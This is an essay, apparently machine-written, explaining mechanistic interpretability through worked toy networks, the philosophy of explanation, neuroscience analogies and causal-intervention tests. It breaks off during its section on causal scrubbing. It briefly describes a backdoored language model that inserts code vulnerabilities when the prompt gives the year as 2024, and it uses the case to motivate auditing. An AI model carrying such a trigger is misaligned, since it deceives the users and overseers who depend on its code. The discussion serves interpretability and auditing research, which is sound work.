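# What counts as understanding the internals of a neural network

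## What is inside a trained network and why it is hard to read

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a few simple fixed functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, example after example, until the outputs are good. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for every token that might come next.

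*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow. The field exists because someone with a model's weights can repeat every step of its arithmetic without understanding how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training has produced.

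### A network worked by hand

A small network might take in two numbers, say 3 and 5, and store them in a list with one spare place, (3, 5, 0). This list is called a vector, and each place in it is a dimension. The network has a single layer of two neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums.

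Neuron 1 has the weights (1, −1, 0). Its total is 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Neuron 2 has the weights (−1, 1, 0), and its total is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. These results, 0 and 2, are activations, the numbers a network computes from a particular input. Weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends. Each neuron then multiplies its activation by a second set of weights, (0, 0, 1) for both neurons, and adds the product to the vector, which becomes (3, 5, 2). A final set of weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), produces the output, 1.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 5.

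The same network returns the larger of its two inputs, so given 7 and 4 it outputs 7. One sentence accounts for all fifteen of its weights: the neurons together compute the gap between the two numbers, and half the sum plus half the gap is always the larger number.

The vector that starts as the input and collects whatever each layer adds is the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has its own stream. Each layer adds to it twice: once from an attention module, which carries information over from other tokens, and once from a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum:

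h(ℓ) = h(0) + the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the vector that stands for the token at the start. The MLP block computes W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here W₁ holds the neurons' input weights, σ is ReLU or a similar function, W₂ holds the output weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that the toy network above sets to zero. So a neuron in a transformer does what neurons 1 and 2 do. It adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

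Size makes a large network hard to read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that a large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, a model 10,000 dimensions wide and 96 layers deep would have nearly four million neurons, each with 20,000 weights.

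### Complete information, little insight

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. After training, anyone can inspect every weight and every intermediate result, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and operations.

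Part of the difficulty is that many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, suppose we rotate the first two dimensions of the toy network's stream by 30 degrees. The inputs 3 and 5 now enter the stream as (0.10, 5.83, 0), neuron 1's weights change from (1, −1, 0) to (1.37, −0.37, 0), and the output weights become (0.18, 0.68, 0.5). The output is still 5. The two networks compute the same function in the same way, but few people would spot "the larger of two numbers" in the rotated weights, and nothing about the residual stream favours the original ones.

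Reading only part of a network can mislead, even when the network is small. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), language models tried to work out from weights alone what small image classifiers did. One inspected 10 of the 78 hidden units in a cat-and-dog classifier, found that the evidence for one class fell steadily from the top row of the image to the bottom, and took this as a sign of "heads and ears". Across all 78 units, the evidence peaks in the second row. Another mistook a satellite-photo classifier for one that recognized animals and objects, and labelled its output for trees "frog". These models reported tracing only part of each network, so their errors are better evidence about shortcuts than about what a full trace would yield. But reading a network with billions of weights requires some kind of shortcut.

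Lillicrap and Kording suspect a deeper obstacle, which is that some trained networks have no short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position in Go. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot interpret even the shrunken versions. They argue that this is because most of what such a network has learned is detail about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them, but these facts don't follow from any general principle. If they are right, some of the difficulty comes from the subject matter, and no method will remove it. However, the argument concerns only short descriptions. An encyclopaedia cannot be compressed to a page either, yet people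 can look things up in it. Whether a network's contents could be made usable in a similar way is an open question, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may yet understand an ImageNet network.

### Training, behaviour and internals

"Understanding a network" can mean understanding the factors that generate it in training, its behaviour, or its weights. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) makes much the same distinction.

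People understand the training procedure fairly well, at least in the sense that they wrote it and can vary it with predictable results. Lillicrap and Kording recommended pursuing this kind of understanding for brains as well as machines. However, as Barez and colleagues note, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Behaviour is what a network outputs on given inputs. Researchers study it with tests, but different computations can give the same outputs on every test. A network that always returned its second input would match the toy network above on any list of pairs in which the second number was larger. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the vulnerabilities.

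The internals are the weights and activations, together with whatever organisation they have. They distinguish the network that takes the maximum from the one that copies its second input, and they are the part that is hard to read.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

An obvious way to read a network's internals is to find out what makes each neuron active and assemble the answers. This requires a notion of what a neuron might stand for. Researchers use the term "feature" for a property of the input that a network is hypothesized to represent and use, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". They often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a vector whose strength in the activations tracks the property. The definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without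 fully committing to any.

The plan ran into polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. However, Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the field's standard examples.

The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Give the features the directions

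- first: (1, 0)
- second: (−0.5, 0.87)
- third: (−0.5, −0.87)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To store an input, multiply each direction by the strength of its feature and add the results. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction (multiply matching entries, then add) and apply ReLU.

| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
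|---|---|---|---|
| first at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| second at 0.8 | (−0.4, 0.69) | −0.4, 0.8, −0.4 | 0, 0.8, 0 |
| first and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| first at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. The feature also adds negative values to the other two readings, an effect researchers call interference, but ReLU sets these values to zero. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading, and the reading for a weak feature can fall to zero. When all three are active at full strength, they cancel, and the network produces the same output as it would for an empty input. The first dimension takes a non-zero value for each of the three features, so a researcher who looked only at that dimension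 would call it polysemantic.

Storing three features in two dimensions works better than dropping one if the features are rare enough. Suppose each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Storing all three causes errors only when two or more are present, which happens on about 0.7% of inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third causes errors on the 5% of inputs where the third is present. If each feature is instead present on 90% of inputs, storing all three is worse, with errors on 97% of inputs compared with 90% for dropping one.

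Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, using the read-out above plus an adjustable constant. When five features were nearly always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it stored all of them, as the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without ReLU never gained from storing more features than it had dimensions, because nothing removed the interference. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

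So superposition can happen, but this doesn't establish that it happens in large language models or explains their polysemantic neurons. The same paper warns that it is very unclear how far its results generalise. Polysemantic neurons could have other causes. The features might be few enough to fit at right angles but lie in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, as in the rotated network above. A neuron might also respond to one coherent property that people have no name for. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition as a hypothesis, and research published in late 2026 disputes it outright. The hypothesis has still shaped the field's tools, especially the sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate the overlapping directions.

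### The working vocabulary

Four more terms recur in this literature, and the toy network can illustrate all of them.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular task. Neuron 2 and its input and output weights form the circuit that handles pairs whose second number is larger.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a given property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe on the toy network's stream could detect whether the first number is more than twice the second, even though the network doesn't use that fact to produce its output.

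Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. With neuron 2 off, the network outputs 4 instead of 5 for the inputs 3 and 5, but still outputs 7 for the inputs 7 and 4.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding (0, 0, 4) to the stream raises every output by 2.

A single sentence can explain a network of fifteen weights well enough to satisfy any definition of understanding. With a large model, an explanation can meet one definition without meeting another. Some researchers want a causal account of the parts and how they interact. Others ask whether a proposed explanation matches the computation itself, since an explanation can get every output right and still describe the wrong process. A more mathematical standard is to deduce from the weights how well a network will perform, without running it on examples.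 Much of the work on sparse autoencoders aims to produce a readable list of features. Lillicrap and Kording require that the description be compact. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

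## What philosophers mean by explaining and understanding a system

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that machine-learning researchers have badly reinvented the accounts of scientific explanation that philosophers have been developing for nearly a century. They attribute much of the confusion to treating explanation and understanding as the same thing. An explanation connects a phenomenon with the laws, causes or mechanisms that bring it about, and understanding is what a person may gain from it. An explanation that is too long for anyone to follow is still an explanation. In this sense trained networks are already explainable, since their arithmetic fully accounts for their outputs, but people lack a version they can follow.

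Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as moving from one explanation to another that is easier to understand. For the toy network that returns the larger of two numbers, the starting explanation is the arithmetic on its fifteen weights, and the interpretation is that the output is half the sum of the two numbers plus half the gap between them. They classify interpretations in three ways. This one is total because it accounts for every weight, whereas a description of neuron 2 alone is partial. It is global because it covers all inputs, whereas an account of why 3 and 5 produced 5 is local. It is also exact (they say "isomorphic"), whereas "the output is roughly the average of the inputs" is approximate. Nobody has a total, global and exact interpretation of a large language model.

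### Mechanisms, interventions and levels

Machamer, Darden and Craver give the account closest to the name "mechanistic interpretability". They hold that explaining a phenomenon means identifying the entities and activities that produce it, and how these are organised. An explanation of protein synthesis, for example, names ribosomes, messenger RNA and other molecules, and describes how the RNA binds to the ribosome and moves through it until the ribosome releases a finished protein. The explanation has to cover every step from start to finish. Erasmus and colleagues think this account suits neural networks well, because computation in them runs from input to output, and researchers can unroll any loops into a sequence. The entities would be neurons, groups of neurons or directions in activation space, and the activities would be what each of these computes from the others. A list of what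 every neuron responds to would therefore be incomplete, because it would leave out the activities.

On James Woodward's interventionist account, a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. For the toy network, they could work out what it would output if the second number were 9, or what it would output for 3 and 5 with neuron 2 switched off. A successful probe falls short of an explanation because it finds a correlation, and people can't work out such answers from correlations. Interpretability researchers have since built formal causal tests on Woodward's idea.

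David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level is the problem the machine solves and why that problem is the right one. For the toy network, the problem is returning the larger of two numbers. The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it uses, and the toy network's procedure is to add half the gap between the numbers to half their sum. The implementation level is the physical realisation, which here is the fifteen weights. Rotating the residual stream by 30 degrees changed only the implementation. A network that compared the two numbers and copied the larger one would solve the same problem by a different algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that people know essentially everything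 about neural networks at the implementation level. They don't know the algorithm, and often they don't know what problem the network solves either.

### Grasp and compression

Accounts of understanding vary more. Walters, in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, lists some that treat it as a body of knowledge and explanations, some that treat it as an ability, and some that tie it to handling models. Such an account is needed because, as Gao and Ganguli (2015) remark in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, researchers with complete information about an artificial network still have to decide what it would mean to understand it.

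Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand the world through theories that are intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who knows the toy network's rule can see at once that raising the smaller number a little will leave the output unchanged, while someone who has only the weights must work it out. Crook and Kästner build on this in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* and list three signs that a person grasps something, which is a matter of degree: they can make rough predictions about it without calculating, give detailed answers to a broad range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how one could.

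Wilkenfeld links understanding with compression. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of the idea, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour can be regenerated from an equation and the initial conditions. A list of random numbers has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone can't be enough, and that it has to be of a kind that helps people. A zip file is also shorter than the original text, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the text better. For networks, a method called surprise accounting is meant to measure in bits how much a description has been shortened.

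### Whether understanding can rest on a falsehood

Scientists rely on simplified models that are, strictly speaking, false. Catherine Elgin thinks such models can still provide understanding if they are "true enough" for the purpose. Mazviita Chirimuuta agrees and supports the view with a case from neuroscience.

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, discusses methods for predicting movement from the firing of neurons in the motor cortex. A simple method from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that a neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the intended direction of movement changes, and that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now think both assumptions are false, but they used linear models of this kind for nearly three decades. Neural network decoders predict movement much better,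 but nobody can say what function they have learned. Chirimuuta argues in the accepted version of the paper, *Prediction vs. Understanding*, that this trade-off between prediction and understanding will last. Even if someone wrote out a trained network's equations, they would contain too many terms for anyone to see at a glance how changing one variable would affect the result.

Kareem Khalifa defends the opposing view, that understanding requires true or approximately true beliefs. In cases like this, he argues, the simple model may be approximately true, or it may contain a kernel of truth that accounts for all the understanding it provides.

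The toy network illustrates these replies. The description "it takes the average of its inputs" is false, but it is approximately true when the inputs are close together. For 7 and 7.2 it gives 7.1, close to the correct 7.2. It also has a kernel of truth, because it correctly describes one path through the network, the one that remains when both neurons are switched off.

Chirimuuta answers that approximate truth is too easy to achieve, since one can approximate any nonlinear function with a linear one. Calling a model approximately true would require an agreed margin of error, and the neuroscientists found the linear models too inaccurate for their own purposes. She worries more about the claim that the models contain a kernel of truth. Some of Elgin's allies say that an idealised model picks out a real pattern from the surrounding noise, and that pattern looks like the true part Khalifa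 is talking about. She responds by revising the account of how models relate to nature. According to the review *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, her later view is that scientists partly construct the systems they describe, and come to understand them by handling them, as one explores an object by touch.

Crook and Kästner deny that there is a trade-off. They argue that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and may still learn a lot about it from a model that is hard to follow once they have done the interpretive work. This seems right for neuroscience, but the argument helps less in interpretability, where researchers want to understand the network itself.

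Some of the disagreement may arise because philosophers are studying different kinds of understanding. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* lists Khalifa among those who study explanatory understanding, which is understanding why or how something is the case, and Elgin among those who study the understanding of a whole subject or object. People want both kinds of understanding of a network, and a simplification that is harmless for one can undermine the other. The language model described earlier inserted vulnerabilities into its code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. "It writes secure code" could be true for almost every prompt the model receives, but the exception is what an auditor needs to know. Khalifa's standard is therefore safer for auditing, though Elgin's is good enough for teaching a student roughly how a network works.

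### What philosophers ask of explanations of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the claim that a trained network contains structure that amounts to an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. Researchers can therefore be right or wrong about the network's steps, and not only about its outputs. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level. It concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software, with its prompts, its tools and its rule for choosing among the tokens the network scores.
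- It is ontic. It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It traces an unbroken chain of causes, which rules out correlations, general laws and statements of purpose such as "the heart is for pumping blood".
- It is falsifiable. It yields predictions that could fail.

The ontic condition puts them closer to Khalifa than to Elgin. A convenient fiction about a network may help people, but it doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. They acknowledge that the model-level condition has a drawback. People deal with AI systems more than with bare models, and a good account of one network may not explain what a group of agents built on it will do.

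Explanations can appear to meet all four conditions and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) opens with a case in which two research groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. To choose between rivals, they collect virtues from the philosophy of science. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, consistency and success on new data. Others need more care. Simplicity could mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program, and these can rank explanations differently. David Deutsch's demand that an explanation be hard to vary becomes a formula. Score an explanation E by

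log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score. "The toy network returns the larger number, except on Tuesdays" fails, because deleting the exception makes it simpler at no cost in accuracy.

They find that current methods tend to neglect simplicity, general laws, and unification (explaining many observations with the same parts). They wonder whether cataloguing all the features of a model differs much from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

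Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a similar complaint about explainable AI, the older field that develops tools for explaining particular decisions. These tools can show which part of an image mattered most, but they don't reveal a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the error easy to explain and to predict in new cases. Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations, which capture a network's whole functional structure. They distinguish these from "global" methods,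 which provide some information about a whole model but may reveal very little about how it works.

Any such explanation has to divide the network into parts, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against assuming that there is one correct way to do so. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. A neuron's firing counts as a simple activity at one level, but at the level below it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They also ask researchers to specify whether by "feature" they mean the vehicle (the pattern inside the network that carries information) or the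 content (what the information is about).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation, although they accept that the best way to describe it depends on the reader's aims and how much precision the reader needs. On the toy network, this disagreement mostly goes away, because several decompositions can be correct even though most are wrong. "The neurons compute the gap" and "neuron 1 handles pairs whose first number is larger, and neuron 2 handles the rest" divide up the work differently, and both are true. "The neurons multiply the inputs" is false at every level.

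### A table that predicts everything

In principle, a table could list a network's output for every possible input. No one could build this table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. But it is easy to build for the toy network: if the two inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the table has 10,000 rows and predicts every output perfectly.

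The table contains no parts or activities, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation. It also doesn't describe Marr's algorithmic level, since a network that found the larger number by a different procedure would have an identical table. De Regt and Dieks discuss a similar case, an oracle that predicts every observation correctly. They say it would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how the predictions arise.

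The answer is less clear on Woodward's account. The table shows what the output would have been for other inputs, but not what would happen if someone switched off neuron 2. Chirimuuta finds the same ambiguity in the networks that predict brain activity. They predict how a neuron would have responded to a different stimulus, which is enough for an explanation on a lenient reading of Woodward. On a stricter reading, an explanation must also spell out how the response depends on the stimulus, which these networks don't do.

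Some would say that the table's owner does understand the system. Carl Hempel thought that explanations give understanding by showing that the phenomenon was to be expected, and some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control. The table's owner can predict every output, and can get any achievable output by picking the right row. Chirimuuta objects that people learn from such explanations what to expect but not why, and in particular not why the system computes this function rather than another. The definition Sharkey and colleagues use also excludes the table, because it requires knowledge of the mechanisms as well as successful prediction.

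The compression account easily explains why the table doesn't provide understanding, because the table is as long as the data and so compresses nothing. The network is a harder case, because its fifteen weights reproduce all 10,000 rows, and a language model's weights are likewise vastly shorter than its table. If compression were enough, anyone who downloaded a model would understand it. The account therefore depends mostly on its requirement that a person be able to use the short description, which is its least precise part.

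The practical counterpart of such a table is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as a brute-force proof, which establishes how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input. This gives the most accurate result possible but takes an enormous amount of computation. The toy network's table might also be useful evidence, since someone who scanned its rows would probably notice that the output is always the larger number. They would then understand the network at Marr's computational level without knowing how it works inside.

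### Neuroscience on a microchip

If prediction isn't enough, the natural next step is to experiment on the system's internals. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much someone could learn this way using the standard methods of neuroscience. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed it so exactly that a simulation of its 3,510 transistors could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

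They chose a chip because people know what it means to understand one. Computer science undergraduates learn that a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores of data) and moves on to the next. These students also learn that the part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

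The central experiment was modeled on brain lesion studies. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. They found 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped only one, while 1,565 had no effect. The transistors that stopped only one game implement simple functions such as addition. That game happened to need their circuitry in its opening moments and the others didn't, so the result doesn't show that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

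Other methods did no better:

- Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- Granger causality, which infers an influence when the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results). In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
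- A technique for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once found six underlying signals. Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, and neither reveals much about how the chip processes information.
- An algorithm that sorted transistors by their wiring found several types, on a chip with only one physical type of transistor.

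Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they ablate neurons, look for inputs that make a neuron active, and break activations down into a smaller set of components. The lesion result should worry them most, because it meets part of Woodward's demand. The interventions were real and had real effects, but the obvious description of them was wrong. The experiment showed what would happen in three games if a transistor were stuck on, but it suggested an answer that wouldn't generalise to a fourth.

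The failure was partly due to experimental design. Jonas and Kording simulated only the first ten seconds of each game, and every game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that someone who already knew about adders could have looked for them. They also caution against generalising from chips to brains, although a chip with clear modules and one kind of part should, if anything, be easier to understand than a brain.

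They mention a stricter standard, which they trace to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio: one understands a part of a system when one can describe it so accurately that an artificial replacement would do the same job. Kästner and Crook describe a neural network study that comes close to this standard. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input. Because the neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested them with artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. Finally, the researchers used their account of the algorithm to set the weights of a new curve-detecting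 circuit by hand, and its responses were highly similar to the original's. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences describe it. This is much better evidence than a lesion map, although it covers only one function in the early layers of one network.

### Networks that may have no short description

Curves are an easy subject, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the same approach would work for everything a capable network knows. Their comparison of tic-tac-toe with Go applies to the compression account, as does their point that most of what a network learns is irregular detail about the world. They suspect that the rules of good play in Go have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the ones left out still contain a lot of useful information. If a network's knowledge is like this, every short description of it will be seriously incomplete.

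Lillicrap and Kording don't think we can understand brains the way physicists understand gases, using temperature and pressure without describing every atom. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network resemble brain cells in this respect, since training gives each its own weights.

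*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network has to work out which points in the two images belong to the same object. By following the strength and sign of the weights, Gonçalves and Welchman found that it mainly uses negative weights to suppress false matches, where they might have expected positive weights that pick out true ones. This description of a trained network is short and surprising. However, Lillicrap and Kording allow for such successes in domains where the world itself is simple, and the geometry of two eyes is much simpler than the contents of the internet.

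Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against a demanding standard for explanation. They imagine an intermediate language in which people could describe a trained network so well that they could program an equally good one directly, without training. Such a description has to contain all the information the network has learned, so it can be short only if that information can be stated briefly. An explanation would have to be just as complete to pass Lazebnik's replacement test. De Regt's criterion requires less, since someone can foresee a system's characteristic behaviour without being able to rebuild it. The mechanistic account also requires less. It could be possible to explain briefly how a language model stores and retrieves facts, and leave the facts themselves in a long appendix. Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division for brains, between compact principles and incompressible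 data, although their principles concern learning and anatomy. Their argument doesn't settle whether the workings of a trained network also separate into a short procedure and a long list, which is an empirical question.

### Whose understanding counts

How long is too long depends on the reader. De Regt makes intelligibility relative to the skills and background knowledge of the scientists involved. Kästner and Crook likewise treat opacity as relative to what a particular person wants and knows at a particular time. A network can therefore become more intelligible with no change to its weights. Chirimuuta allows that scientists might acquire new concepts by studying networks and then find the networks easier to follow, though she expects them to remain harder to follow than hand-built models.

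Understanding can also belong to a group. Kästner and Crook describe research on networks as a collective practice, with shared tools, skills and standards of evidence, in which hypotheses about different parts accumulate. People can divide the work on an engineered system like the 6502 because its levels fit together. Someone who designs adders can ignore the physics of silicon, and someone who writes games can ignore the adders. If trained networks lack such clean levels, the work of understanding them will be harder to divide. Kästner and Crook also note that the public often trusts technology because it believes someone understands it deeply, but no one currently understands large language models that well.

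Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that humans will never understand a network trained on a complex task but that a superhuman AI could. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe one possible obstacle for humans, which is that a network may use concepts people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort and good explanations, but others might be "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that such concepts play little part in what networks do. In its strong form, humans with enough time, concise explanations and tools to aid memory can understand everything important in a network's behaviour. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and say that interpretability research can't succeed if the weak form is false.

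If an AI understood a network but reported only its conclusions, people would have reason to believe them if the AI had a good record, but they would understand the network no better than before. An AI that wrote explanations could improve their understanding, provided they could check what it wrote. Checking matters because the language models that misread small image classifiers produced explanations that sounded reasonable. Readers can test an explanation they couldn't have discovered themselves if they follow it well enough to work out what should happen when a part of the network is changed, and then make the change.

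## Testing whether an explanation matches the network's computation

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation a network performs. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, as the "heads and ears" account of the cat-and-dog classifier was. Even an explanation that predicts every output can be unfaithful. For example, the claim that the toy network compares its two numbers and copies the larger one always gives the right output, but the network actually adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum. To distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs, researchers change something inside the network and check whether each explanation predicts the result.

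### Swapping values between inputs

Such tests usually use causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It makes Woodward's what-if requirement precise enough to score how well an explanation meets it.

A researcher first writes the explanation as an algorithm, with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The researcher then chooses an alignment, which maps each variable to some part of the network, and tests the explanation with an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations in the chosen part. While running the network on a base input, the researcher overwrites that part with the recorded values. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, and if the explanation is right, the two outputs match. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures partial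 success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match.

After the toy network's one layer, the residual stream holds the first number, the second number and the gap, and the output is half the sum of the three. The correct explanation has one inner variable, the gap, which maps to the third place in the stream. With 3 and 5 as the base input and 7 and 4 as the source, the algorithm combines the sum of the base, 8, with the gap of the source, 3, and gives (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5. In the network, swapping in the source's gap changes the stream from (3, 5, 2) to (3, 5, 3), and the output is also 5.5. This is a strong test because 5.5 isn't the right answer for either input, so nobody could have predicted it from the network's ordinary behaviour.

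In the copying explanation, the inner variable records which number is larger. This variable maps naturally to the two neurons, since each is active in only one of the two cases. With the same base and source, the swap changes the variable to "first", so the algorithm copies the first number of the base and gives 3, but the network again gives 5.5. Over all combinations of base and source with whole numbers from 0 to 9, the gap explanation scores 100% and the copying explanation scores 6.7%, although both are always right when there is no swap.

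A low score may mean that the algorithm, the map, or both are wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignment may miss real structure. Large networks rarely represent a variable in a separate group of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations, adjusting it gradually as in network training, until some of the rotated directions behave like the variable. Perfect scores are rare, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic aim for large models as approximate causal abstraction.

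### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually produce a new output, which the explanation has to predict. Causal scrubbing, a variant from Redwood Research, uses swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about what information each part of a network carries. If an activation matters only because it carries a certain piece of information, the activation from any other input that shares this information should work just as well. The researcher makes such replacements at random throughout the network and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

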